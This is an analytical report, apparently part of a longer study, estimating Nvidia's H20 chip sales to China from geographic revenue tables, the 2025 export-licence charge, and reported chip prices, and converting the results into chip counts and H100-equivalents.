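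In May 2025 he thought two of Nvidia's statements contradicted each other. Nvidia attributed 53% of its revenue for the April quarter to customers outside the United States. If the $9.0 billion billed to Singapore came from American customers, he argued, the American share should have been 68%, leaving 32% for everyone else. But the 53% counts everything billed outside the United States, whoever ordered it, while the 99% concerns who placed the orders and doesn't apply to the full $9.0 billion. His confusion was understandable, because Nvidia used "customers outside of the United States" for a figure that included the Singapore offices of American companies.

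He also asked why the 10-K listed NVIDIA Singapore Pte Ltd as a significant subsidiary. The subsidiary is a seller, while the geographic table sorts revenue by facts about the buyer. Its outside revenue in 2025 was $104 billion, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026). That is several times the most Nvidia has billed to customers in Singapore in any year.

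His best argument concerns the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped the sales. It reported $5.5 billion of China revenue for that quarter, so if it had billed every H20 to China, only $0.9 billion would have been left for all other products. Singapore revenue rose in the same quarter by what he put at $3 billion, about twice its usual quarterly increase. He inferred that Nvidia had billed at least $1 billion of H20s to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and guessed that these companies were ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba.

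The reasoning has several faults:

- The jump was $2.7 billion, and about half of it only made up for the fall in the previous quarter. Compared with October 2024, the row had grown by $1.3 billion in six months.
- He called the January 2025 fall the first ever, though the row had also fallen in January 2024.
- He assumed that only Chinese companies buy H20s. In the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China.

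The conclusion may still be right, and may even be too cautious. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the July quarter, so the $2.8 billion in the China row is a rough estimate of what it bills to China for everything else. If that amount was similar in the April quarter, H20s made up about $2.7 billion of that quarter's $5.5 billion in the China row, and Nvidia billed the other $1.9 billion or so of H20s elsewhere.

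The figures by headquarters also strongly suggest that Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20 chips through foreign offices, which was legal at the time. In the April quarter, Chinese-headquartered customers bought $9.6 billion of Nvidia products, $4.1 billion more than Nvidia billed to China. In the July quarter, the gap fell to $1.2 billion as H20 sales to China stopped. These figures don't prove that the invoices went to Singapore. Revenue billed to Singapore rose in the July quarter, so growth in American orders must have more than offset any lost H20 sales there.

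### Customs data as a check

Customs records are useful here because they track goods across borders, whereas Nvidia's table records where customers were billed. If the chips billed to Singapore mostly went to data centres in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, those countries' server imports should be at least as large as the revenue Nvidia reports for Singapore. If the chips mostly went to the United States, South-East Asian imports could be far smaller.

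In August 2025, kakashiii111 wrote that over $8 billion of GPUs had been shipped to South-East Asian countries, roughly comparable to Nvidia's Singapore revenue. He cited the similarity as a reason to doubt that American companies had bought all the GPUs. The text of his post doesn't give the period or the trade statistics behind the figure, so the comparison is crude.

Even so, the $8 billion figure fits central invoicing better than he implied. It was less than the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore in the July quarter if it covered one quarter, and less than half of the $19.2 billion billed over the half-year if it covered both. Some of the imports must also have contained chips that Nvidia billed to Taiwan or the United States. Unless the trade figures missed many shipments, a substantial part of what Nvidia billed to Singapore went outside South-East Asia.

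Two totals of similar size may also cover different goods. American cloud companies build data centres in South-East Asia, and servers for those sites would look the same in customs records as servers for a Chinese tenant or a smuggler. A server's declared price includes memory, other parts and the manufacturer's margin, while Nvidia's revenue includes only what Nvidia charged. Servers also cross the border weeks or months after Nvidia books the chip sale, and that delay matters a good deal when revenue is growing this fast.

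Customs data on how many servers leave South-East Asia again, compared with the number installed there, would be useful for detecting diversion. Smugglers have every reason to misdeclare servers or not declare them at all, so low recorded exports to China would be weak evidence that none had gone. A large gap between recorded imports and the servers that inspectors can find in local data centres would be much stronger evidence of diversion. Nvidia's revenue by region provides none of these counts.

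## The H20 export licence and the $4.5 billion charge

Nvidia published revenue from the H20, its data centre chip for China, for three quarters of fiscal 2026 because the US government had halted the sales and left the company with stock it did not expect to sell. Outsiders can use these figures to track one AI chip's revenue without guessing how much of Nvidia's reported China revenue came from other products.

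### The licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to any company with its head office or ultimate parent in one of those countries. The requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast the chip reads its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. Officials cited a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to the company's disclosure filing (Nvidia, 2025).

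In the same filing, Nvidia warned that it might book up to about $5.5 billion of H20 charges in the quarter to 27 April. Stephen Nellis of Reuters pointed out that Nvidia did not indicate how many licences the government might grant. On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter and attributed the difference to materials it could reuse. Because the $5.5 billion was an upper limit, the gap of about $1 billion is only a rough guide to the value of those materials.

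### H20 revenue by quarter

| Quarter ending | H20 revenue | Share of data centre revenue | H20 sales Nvidia lost or hoped for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12% | $2.5 billion it could not ship |
| 27 July 2025 | About $650 million, none of it to customers based in China | 1.6% | About $8.0 billion lost |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | 0.1% | $2–5 billion, if political obstacles eased |

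Nvidia made all $4.6 billion of the April quarter's H20 sales before 9 April, in the first 72 days of the quarter. It was unable to ship another $2.5 billion in the remaining 19 days, which would have been about twice the earlier daily rate. Chinese demand was growing. Reuters had reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s because of the boom in DeepSeek's cheap models. But chip companies often ship more towards the end of a quarter, and some customers may have been trying to buy before a ban, so the faster rate is not a reliable measure of how many chips they needed.

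The $8.0 billion figure for the July quarter is less certain because it is a forecast of sales that never took place. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress described it both as orders Nvidia had planned for and as orders it would have had without the controls. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, told her it was roughly $3 billion more than most people had thought. If he was right, outsiders working without product figures had underestimated planned H20 sales by more than a third.

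The halt is hard to see in the China row, which was still $2.8 billion by billing location. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress put China at a low-single-digit percentage of data centre revenue for the July quarter. If that means 1–3%, Chinese customers bought $0.4–1.2 billion of data centre products, none of them H20s. Gaming cards and other goods would account for the remaining $1.6–2.4 billion, if Nvidia assigned sales to China the same way for both figures.

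### What an inventory charge measures

An inventory charge measures what a company has spent, or must still spend, on goods it no longer expects to sell. Going by the notes to Nvidia's accounts for the April quarter, the H20 calculation worked roughly like this:

1. Nvidia took its H20 stock at cost, meaning what it had paid for chips and materials and not what customers would have paid for them.
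2. It estimated how much of the stock it could still sell and wrote off the rest, which came to $1.9 billion.
3. It added $2.6 billion for H20 supplies that it had ordered but not yet received, and no longer needed.
4. It left out materials that it could use in other products.

Nvidia recorded the $4.5 billion charge as a cost, so it did not affect the quarter's revenue of $44.1 billion. On the adjusted measure Nvidia prefers, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) was 61.0%, and would have been 71.3% without the charge.

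The supplier commitments were larger than the stock because Nvidia orders far ahead. It has at times faced lead times of more than 12 months, and it can't cancel some of its orders. Part of the $4.5 billion was therefore probably for H20s that nobody had built yet.

The $4.5 billion charge reflects the cost of goods, whereas lost revenue is what customers would have paid. Nvidia put its lost revenue for the two quarters to July at $2.5 billion and $8.0 billion, or $10.5 billion in total. Kress said the charge related to orders Nvidia had received before 9 April, including some that it would have filled after July. The charge and the lost revenue therefore cover largely the same goods, and adding them together would count those goods twice.

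The charge covers only goods that Nvidia still had or had yet to receive, so it does not measure how many H20s Nvidia shipped. The number left over is also hard to work out, because the $4.5 billion combines finished chips with materials and supplier contracts. The H20s that Nvidia did ship are included in the $4.6 billion of revenue, which "From H20 revenue to a count of chips" converts into units.

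### The sales value of the written-off goods

Dividing the goods' cost by one minus the gross margin gives an estimate of what they would have sold for. At a 60% margin, for example, each dollar of sales costs Nvidia 40 cents, so goods that cost $4.5 billion would sell for about $11.3 billion.

Nvidia does not publish a margin for the H20. Its company-wide margin of 71.3% is a reasonable upper estimate, since weakening a chip to meet export rules is likely to lower its price more than its manufacturing cost. The lower two margins in the table are round numbers chosen to show how much the result depends on the margin.

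| Assumed gross margin | Sales value of the stock ($1.9 billion at cost) | Sales value of stock and supplier commitments ($4.5 billion at cost) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $3.8 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 60% | $4.8 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 71.3% | $6.6 billion | $15.8 billion |

The order figures fall within the range in the last column. If the charge covered the full cost of the $10.5 billion in sales that Nvidia lost through July, the margin on them would have been about 57%. But Kress said there were later orders as well. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, mentioned an earlier figure of about $15 billion for the whole effect on China sales, which Kress neither confirmed nor corrected. At $15 billion, the margin would have been about 70%. (Subtracting $10.5 billion from $15 billion also leaves $4.5 billion, but that is a coincidence. The remainder would be later sales at their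 selling price, not the charge.)

All of these estimates assume that the charge captured the full cost of finished H20s, which it probably did not. Nvidia left out reusable materials and may not yet have committed to all the assembly and testing. The finished chips would then have cost more than $4.5 billion and sold for more than the table shows. The estimates could also be too high, if Nvidia had bought parts in the wrong proportions or more than its customers' orders required.

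### The sale outside China

In May, Nvidia's Kress said the H20 had no market outside China, and Huang spoke of inventory "that cannot be sold or repurposed". Mobile World Live reported that Richard Windsor, founder of the industry blog Radio Free Mobile, had also thought sales in other markets unlikely, because he estimated the H20's computing throughput at 14% of the H100's. Yet by the end of July Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China.

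Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the July quarter reported that this sale had allowed the company to release $180 million of the reserve. The reserve is the amount by which Nvidia has marked down stock in its books. When Nvidia sells a chip it has already marked down to zero, it has no cost left to deduct from the price, so the whole price counts as gross profit. The $180 million is the cost that Nvidia had already charged in April and did not have to charge again.

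The $180 million release raised Nvidia's profit, lifting its adjusted gross margin from 72.3% to 72.7%, but Fortune (2025) described it as a benefit to the "topline", which means revenue. The sale added about $650 million to revenue, so anyone who mistook the release for H20 sales would have put them at less than a third of their real size.

The two numbers also give a rare indication of the H20's margin. If the $180 million was the full original cost of the chips, Nvidia sold them at a gross margin of about 72%, close to its company-wide figure. If Nvidia had written off only part of their cost, the margin was lower, so 72% is a ceiling for this sale. It is not a firm ceiling for the H20 in general, because Chinese buyers may have paid a different price, but the figure suggests that the top row of the table is not the only plausible one.

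Nvidia called the buyer "unrestricted", which should rule out the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. But we still don't know who used the chips. A cloud company, for instance, could have rented them to Chinese customers, and Nvidia would have reported the same revenue.

### The licences and the 15% arrangement

Kress said that the government had begun reviewing licence applications in late July and that a few China-based customers had received licences in the weeks before the August call. According to Capital Brief, Nvidia said in its filing that the licences were granted in August and that it had not shipped any H20s or earned any revenue under them.

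Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump offered to license the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Nvidia described the 15% more cautiously, as an expectation officials had expressed, and said the government had published no regulation to put it into effect. It also warned investors that such a request could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay.

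The government's share would have been $300–750 million on the $2–5 billion of H20 revenue that Kress thought possible in the October quarter. It would have been at most $7.5 million on the $50 million of H20s that Nvidia actually sold.

The accounting would also have affected estimates of chip flows based on revenue. Nvidia's revenue would have shown the full price of the chips if it had booked the payment as a cost, but 15% less for the same chips if it had deducted the payment from revenue. The difference is trivial on $50 million of sales, but on several billion dollars it would have distorted a chip count.

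### The orders that never came

Nvidia left H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the October quarter, but Kress said it could ship $2–5 billion of the chips if geopolitical issues eased, and more if it received more orders. Actual H20 sales were 40 to 100 times smaller, a tiny share of the $51.2 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported for the quarter.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged local companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

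In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the missing orders but did not say how much was due to Beijing. Geopolitics could also include the terms of the US licences. However, some customers already held licences in August, so a lack of US permission does not explain why they bought so little. Pressure from Beijing more likely explains their low purchases, probably together with better Chinese chips and doubts about whether Washington would change the rules again.

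Kress also did not say who bought the $50 million of H20s. Some or all of them may have gone to customers outside China, as in the July quarter. The figure is therefore an upper limit on revenue from licensed H20 sales to China in those three months.

### Why Nvidia disclosed the figures

The H20 had been on the market for over a year when the US imposed the licence requirement, but Nvidia's usual tables had never shown its sales separately. Nvidia disclosed them after the charge because US securities rules require a listed company to explain large changes in its results, and the charge cut its gross margin by ten percentage points.

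To explain the charge, Nvidia had to name the chip and the rule that had made the stock unsellable. Investors also needed to know how much revenue Nvidia would lose, so it gave the $2.5 billion and $8.0 billion figures. It is less clear whether disclosure rules strictly required Nvidia to publish the $4.6 billion of completed sales, but investors could hardly have judged the damage without that figure. Nvidia later also disclosed a $0.4 billion charge on H200s, which "Licensed H200 sales and the China row in fiscal 2027" discusses.

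The record is biased because Nvidia gives better figures for a chip when something has gone wrong with its sales than when it is selling freely. For the H20, the quarters with published revenue include only 72 days of ordinary trade with China. The preceding year, when Nvidia could ship the H20 there without a licence, probably added more chips to China's total, but Nvidia's accounts give no H20 revenue figure for that year.

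### Planned and actual flows

The charge and the order figures are good evidence of what Nvidia expected, as of early April 2025, to sell in China. The company had planned for about $15.1 billion of H20 revenue in the half-year to July: $4.6 billion already received, $2.5 billion due by the end of April and $8.0 billion after that. Chinese customers received H20s worth at most $4.6 billion, or about 30% of the plan.

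The size of the charge suggests that Nvidia was preparing for large sales. Even at a 50% margin, the stock alone would have sold for more than the $2.5 billion of orders it could not ship in April. The $2.6 billion in supplier commitments shows that Nvidia expected to keep making H20s, and a company does not usually commit that much to parts for one market unless it is fairly confident of orders there.

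But the $8.0 billion reflects a plan made under particular conditions. Some of the orders were probably for stockpiles, as some appear to have been in 2023. Six months later, Chinese customers ordered almost nothing, although licences were available to some of them, because Beijing was advising against the H20. Analysts who treated the $8.0 billion as China's normal quarterly demand, and projected it forward once licences resumed, would have greatly overestimated how many chips arrived.

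The unsold H20s do not measure how much computing power China lost, because a company that could not buy them may have rented chips abroad, bought Chinese ones or obtained restricted Nvidia chips through a reseller. None of those substitutes would reduce Nvidia's charge.

### What could have happened to the stock

The write-off reduced the H20s' value in Nvidia's accounts, but the chips still worked and Nvidia still owned them. In June, Fortune (2025) noted that Nvidia had not explained why it had valued the chips at zero instead of selling them to other customers. One likely reason is caution, because the accounting depends on what a company expects to sell at the time, and in May Nvidia expected no buyers.

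The sale outside China used up $180 million of the reserve, about 9% of the $1.9 billion of stock. If the $50 million of H20s sold in the October quarter also came from written-off stock, at a similar margin, they would have used up only about $14 million more. That leaves roughly $1.7 billion of stock at cost, not counting anything suppliers delivered later under the $2.6 billion of commitments.

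Nvidia could have kept these chips in the hope of more licences or found more buyers outside China. It could also have scrapped them or salvaged more parts than it expected in May. Suppliers may never have made some of the H20s covered by the supplier commitments, since Nvidia could settle with a supplier and cancel the work.

Readers can't distinguish between these outcomes using Nvidia's general accounts. The company's quarterly reports combine the reserves for all its products, and a release can come from settling with a supplier as well as from selling a chip. In the April quarter, releases across the company totalled $436 million. Nvidia could later have sold several hundred million dollars' worth of H20s without readers being able to identify the sale in the accounts, unless it chose to disclose it, as it did in August.

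## From H20 revenue to a count of chips

To estimate how much computing power China received, analysts divide Nvidia's revenue by a chip price to get the number of chips, then weight each chip by its performance. They need both steps because Nvidia's data centre chips differ greatly in price and speed. The method suits the H20 unusually well because Nvidia sold the chip almost only in China and disclosed some of the revenue from it.

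### The formula

The usual calculation is:

units = regional revenue × share from data centre chips ÷ average selling price

If a region brings in $10 billion and 60% of that comes from a chip that sells for $12,000, Nvidia sold 500,000 of those chips there.

Nvidia reports regional revenue to the nearest million dollars in its geographic table, but the amount depends heavily on whether Nvidia assigns sales by the customer's billing address or headquarters.

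The share from data centre chips is an estimate, which analysts work out from worldwide product figures and from remarks on earnings calls.

Nvidia does not publish an average selling price for the H20. Analysts rely on prices that reporters got from distributors and unnamed sources, which may differ from what the largest customers paid. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025), an investment research report on China's AI chips, lists ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as the top H20 buyers, with more than 80% of demand in 2024. If those four received a discount, the average price would be well below what small buyers were offered.

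### The easy case: one quarter of published sales

Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to 27 April 2025 (see "The H20 export licence and the $4.5 billion charge"). This figure covers only the H20, so there is no need to estimate the chip's share of a larger total. At $12,000 to $15,000 a chip, it comes to between 307,000 and 383,000 chips.

That price range dates from early 2024, when Nvidia was quoting it to Chinese distributors, according to The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. Other reported prices give quite different counts:

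| Reported price per H20 | What the price covers | Chips for $4.6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $12,000–15,000 | Nvidia's price to distributors, early 2024 | 307,000–383,000 |
| About $15,500 (110,000 yuan) | Some distributors' advertised price, early 2024 | 297,000 |
| $12,000–13,000 | Price reported with a mid-2024 sales forecast | 354,000–383,000 |
| $10,000–12,000 | Past selling price, as reported in May 2025 | 383,000–460,000 |
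| About $25,000 | One eighth of an eight-chip configuration | 184,000 |

The advertised price includes the distributor's markup, which Nvidia never received, so dividing Nvidia's revenue by it gives too few chips.

The May 2025 price range, from a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, is closest in time to the sales. It is lower than the early 2024 range, which fits an earlier Reuters report, described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*, that weak demand had forced Nvidia to cut H20 prices. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes counts of AI chips, assumes $10,000–13,000 per chip for 2025 in its *Methodology*, which puts the quarter's sales at 354,000–460,000 chips. The original estimate of 307,000–383,000 is probably somewhat too low.

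### Boards, servers and networking

The price has to cover the same goods as the revenue. Nvidia sells its data centre products as "systems, subsystems, or modules", according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), so some of the $4.6 billion may have paid for boards and other parts around the chips.

The last row of the table shows the largest possible effect. Wccftech's *NVIDIA plans to make H200 AI chip an appealing option* cites Chinese media reports that a configuration with eight H20s is priced at around $200,000. If Nvidia had sold every H20 that way and kept the full price, the $4.6 billion would have come from only 184,000 chips. That is unlikely, because other companies assemble most servers that contain Nvidia chips. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in 20% of its data centre revenue, which would mean that server parts other than the chips made up less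 than 10% of that revenue. Taking 10% off the H20 revenue lowers the count to 276,000–345,000 at the original prices.

The H20 figure may also include networking equipment, which made up 13% of Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue in the April quarter. If it included networking in that proportion, the count would fall to 268,000–335,000. Nvidia attributed the $4.6 billion to "H20 products" and reports networking separately, so most networking revenue is probably excluded. Either adjustment changes the count less than the choice between the 2024 and 2025 prices.

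### The hard case: H20 sales in 2024

Nvidia published no H20 revenue for 2024, so an estimate has to start from the China row. Fiscal 2025 ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025, which closely matches the calendar year. Nvidia first reported China revenue for that year as $17.1 billion, based on billing location, and later recast it as $25.0 billion, based on customer headquarters.

The first step is to subtract revenue from gaming cards and everything else outside the data centre business. Worldwide, those products brought in about $15.2 billion in fiscal 2025, based on the $130.5 billion of total revenue and $115.3 billion of data centre revenue that Nvidia (2025) reported. China's share is uncertain. In the two quarters around the October 2023 rules, subtracting estimated data centre sales from the China row left $1.0–1.2 billion, about 30% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from such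 products. The same calculation for the July 2025 quarter gives 29–43%. A reasonable range for fiscal 2025 is $4–6 billion, or 26–39% of the worldwide figure.

Some of the remaining data centre revenue came from networking and from weaker chips, including the L20 and L2, which Nvidia had developed for China alongside the H20. Networking was 11% of data centre revenue worldwide, so the H20 might have made up 80–90% of data centre revenue from China, though that range is a guess.

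Carrying the ranges through, with prices of $10,000–15,000, gives:

- by billing location, $8.9–11.8 billion of H20 revenue and 590,000 to 1.18 million chips;
- by headquarters, $15.2–18.9 billion and 1.01 to 1.89 million chips.

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. To see which input is responsible, one can vary each in turn and hold the others at a middle value (a $21.05 billion row, $5 billion of other products, an 85% H20 share and Epoch's central price of $12,200):

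| Input | Range | Number of chips | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China row | $17.1–25.0 billion | 840,000–1.39 million | 550,000 |
| Price | $15,000–10,000 | 910,000–1.36 million | 455,000 |
| Gaming and other products | $6–4 billion | 1.05–1.19 million | 140,000 |
| H20 share of data centre revenue | 80–90% | 1.05–1.18 million | 130,000 |

The choice of row therefore matters most, followed closely by the price. Better information about gaming sales would help much less. The calculation still works for later years because it needs only the total for products outside data centres, which Nvidia still publishes. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) confirmed that the new Edge Computing figure equals the sum of the old categories.

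### Testing the estimate on a known quarter

The April 2025 quarter provides a test of this subtraction because actual H20 sales are known. Using the middle values again, the billing row of $5.5 billion gives an estimate of $3.3 billion in H20 sales, which is 28% too low. The headquarters row of $9.6 billion gives $6.8 billion, which is 47% too high.

The billing row probably gives too low a figure because it leaves out H20s that Nvidia billed to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. The headquarters row must include far more revenue from other products than the subtraction removes. Even if every H20 went to a Chinese-headquartered customer, that row would still contain $5.0 billion of other products, about as much as Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centres that quarter. Chinese companies must therefore have bought a good deal of other data centre equipment.

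The April quarter, for which H20 sales are known, also allows a simpler estimate for fiscal 2025. H20 sales that quarter equaled 83% of the billing row and 48% of the headquarters row. Applying those ratios to fiscal 2025 gives H20 revenue of $14.2 billion and $12.0 billion, much closer together than before. At $12,200 a chip, that is 980,000 to 1.17 million H20s. The largest source of error is now the price rather than the choice of row. Prices of $10,000–15,000 widen the range to 800,000 to 1.42 million.

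These figures may be a little high, because the H20's share of China revenue was probably smaller across fiscal 2025 than in the quarter the ratios come from. The chip was new in early 2024, and in early 2025 Chinese companies were increasing their orders because of DeepSeek.

### Published counts for 2024

The best-known figure is a forecast by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia would ship over one million H20s to China in 2024 for more than $12 billion (TechNode, *Nvidia may earn $12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips*, 2024).

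SemiAnalysis made the forecast halfway through the year. It also expected Huawei to sell about 550,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China*. Epoch AI reports a SemiAnalysis figure of 450,000 for the same chip and year, so the Huawei forecast was apparently about a fifth too high. In February 2025, Reuters again cited an analyst estimate of about one million H20s and over $12 billion. The numbers are so similar that this may be the same estimate rather than independent support for it.

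Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives central estimates for the four quarters of 2024 that add up to 963,000 H20s. The low and high ends of its quarterly ranges add up to 743,000 and 1.25 million, but the true range for the year is narrower unless the quarterly errors all run in the same direction.

The calculation behind them starts from Nvidia's worldwide compute revenue:

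1. Epoch takes compute revenue for each quarter, which came to $102.3 billion for fiscal 2025, and deducts a few per cent for software and cloud services.
2. It assigns about 13% of the rest to the H20.
3. It divides by a price range of $10,000–15,000, using simulations to carry the uncertainty through.
4. It spreads each fiscal quarter's chips over calendar quarters at a constant daily rate.

Before the software deduction, 13% of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion, or 1.09 million chips at $12,200 each. The calendar-year total is lower mainly because fiscal 2025 includes most of January 2025.

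The 13% is based partly on China's share of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Using that share for compute alone introduces two errors, because the China row includes gaming cards and leaves out H20s billed elsewhere. These errors have opposite effects, and they nearly cancelled out in the April 2025 quarter, when the China row was 12.5% of total revenue and the H20 was 13.5% of compute revenue. Epoch's shortcut therefore performed better in that quarter than the detailed subtraction.

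Epoch AI has also compared its model with Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, errors of about 8% and 15%. This supports the general method but does not test the H20 count, because Huang's figures exclude China.

Epoch and SemiAnalysis both estimate roughly one million chips, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Epoch used the Reuters report when choosing its H20 price, and $12 billion for one million chips implies $12,000 each. The estimate from the April 2025 ratios uses separate revenue data and also gives about a million, but it uses Epoch's price. If Nvidia's average price was actually $10,000, all these revenue-based counts are too low.

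The analyst Claus Aasholm gave a much larger estimate, writing in December 2024 that H20 sales were growing 50% a quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well* took his findings to mean that Nvidia was earning tens of billions of dollars from the chip. Later disclosures make that hard to believe. Nvidia had planned to sell $7.1 billion of H20s in the April 2025 quarter. If sales had grown 50% a quarter to reach that level, the previous four quarters combined would have brought in only about $11.4 billion.

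### Published counts for 2025

Epoch AI's central estimates for 2025 total 533,000 H20s, nearly all from before the April licence requirement. That total appears to include the $650 million of H20s that Nvidia sold to a customer outside China. Epoch lists about 17,000 H20s for July to September. Because its method assumes a constant rate within each Nvidia quarter, that figure implies about 58,000 for the whole July quarter, worth $660 million at Epoch's central price. Subtracting those 58,000 leaves about 475,000 for China in 2025.

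In July 2025, Bernstein forecast that the ban would cut Nvidia's H20 revenue that year by about $16.8 billion, and that the company could recover roughly $10.5 billion once sales resumed. At $11,400 a chip, the middle of Epoch's price range for 2025, that recovery would have meant another 920,000 H20s. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the October quarter, so adding Bernstein's forecast to the known sales would have roughly tripled the estimate of China's total for the year.

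Reports of orders can mislead in the same way. Wccftech's *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA's H20 AI* reported that three Chinese companies had ordered a million H20s, worth more than $12 billion, before the restrictions, but that it was unclear whether Nvidia had filled all the orders. Even if all $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the April quarter went towards them, those sales would have covered less than 40% of the orders' value.

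The market research firm IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, or 55% of the market, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. This is more than four times Epoch's H20 count. IDC does not seem to count high in general, since its count of 812,000 Huawei chips is close to Epoch's 800,000.

Most of the gap probably comes from which cards IDC counted. At H20 prices, 2.2 million cards would have cost about $25 billion, but Nvidia's total China revenue for fiscal 2026 was $19.7 billion, including gaming. Many of the cards must therefore have been cheaper models, or have reached China through buyers that Nvidia counts under other regions, such as Taiwanese server makers. Some may have been H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 and server makers shipped in 2025. IDC's figure is a poor guide to China's computing power without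 knowing which cards it covers.

Epoch's H20 count leaves out other Nvidia chips that Chinese companies obtained, including smuggled ones (see "Megaspeed: one Singapore customer and the regional totals").

### Two ways to weight an H20

To add different chips together, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. The H20's conversion rate depends almost entirely on which feature of the two chips they compare.

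An H20 has about 0.15 times the arithmetic performance of an H100. Export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores 2,368. The H200, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, scores 15,832, according to Bernstein figures that Ann Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. The ratio of the two scores is 0.15. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Starts Taking Orders For Its “China-Compliant” H20 AI GPU* compared 16-bit speeds and found the H100 to be 6.68 times as fast, which gives the same ratio.

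Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares 8-bit operations because developers now widely use them for both training and running models. The choice makes no difference here, since both chips run twice as fast when the number of bits halves.

An H20 is equivalent to about 1.2 H100s in memory bandwidth, with 4.0 terabytes a second compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H20 also has more memory, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80.

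| | Number of H20s | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 quarter, at $12,000–15,000 | 307,000–383,000 | 46,000–57,000 | 368,000–460,000 |
| 2024, Epoch's central estimate | 963,000 | 144,000 | 1.16 million |

Arithmetic speed is the better measure for training. The model processes large amounts of text at once, so the chip uses each number it reads from memory in many calculations, and calculation speed limits how fast training runs.

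Memory bandwidth is often the better measure for running a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, but does only a little arithmetic with each. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, SemiAnalysis, 2023) puts one of Nvidia's new chips for China at over 20% faster than the H100 on this kind of work, which matches the H20's bandwidth advantage.

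The advantage depends on how many users a chip serves at once. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Generating one answer therefore takes about one operation per byte read, while generating a batch of 40 takes about 40, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every answer.

Each second, the H20 can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations and read 4.0 trillion bytes from memory, or 37 operations per byte. The H100 can do about 295 operations per byte. In this simplified model, the H20 is 1.2 times as fast as an H100 for batches of up to 37 answers, becomes slower than the H100 once batches exceed about 44, and drops to 0.15 times the H100's speed at about 295. Real systems also read stored data about each conversation, which favours the H20. Long prompts favour the H100, because the chip can process all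 their tokens together.

The estimate for H20s sold in 2024, measured in H100-equivalents, therefore has a very wide range, and a more precise price would hardly narrow it. Lowering the assumed price from $15,000 to $10,000 raises the chip count by half, while switching from the arithmetic weight to the bandwidth weight raises the H100-equivalent total eightfold. The arithmetic weight is the right one for estimating how large a model Chinese companies could train, and the bandwidth weight gives a rough upper limit on how many users they could serve.

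A common shortcut is to divide revenue by the average price of a Hopper chip outside China, which Epoch AI puts at about $25,000. For the $4.6 billion, this gives 184,000 chips. That count overstates the H20s' equivalent in arithmetic performance by a factor of three to four and understates their equivalent in memory bandwidth by at least half. A similar calculation for the H200 needs its own price and weight (see "Licensed H200 sales and the China row in fiscal 2027").

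### The lag between revenue and use

A count based on revenue includes chips that are not yet in use. After Nvidia books a sale, a server maker may still have to build and ship the server, and the final user has to install it in a data centre with enough power and cooling. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and warns that bringing them online can take longer.

The delay matters most while sales are growing. Epoch does not estimate its length for the H20. If it were three months, for example, Chinese companies would have ended 2024 using only the H20s sold by the end of September, about 637,000 on Epoch's figures. That is a third fewer than Nvidia had sold by the end of the year. After sales stopped, new H20s would have kept coming online in China until about July 2025, three months after the licence requirement.

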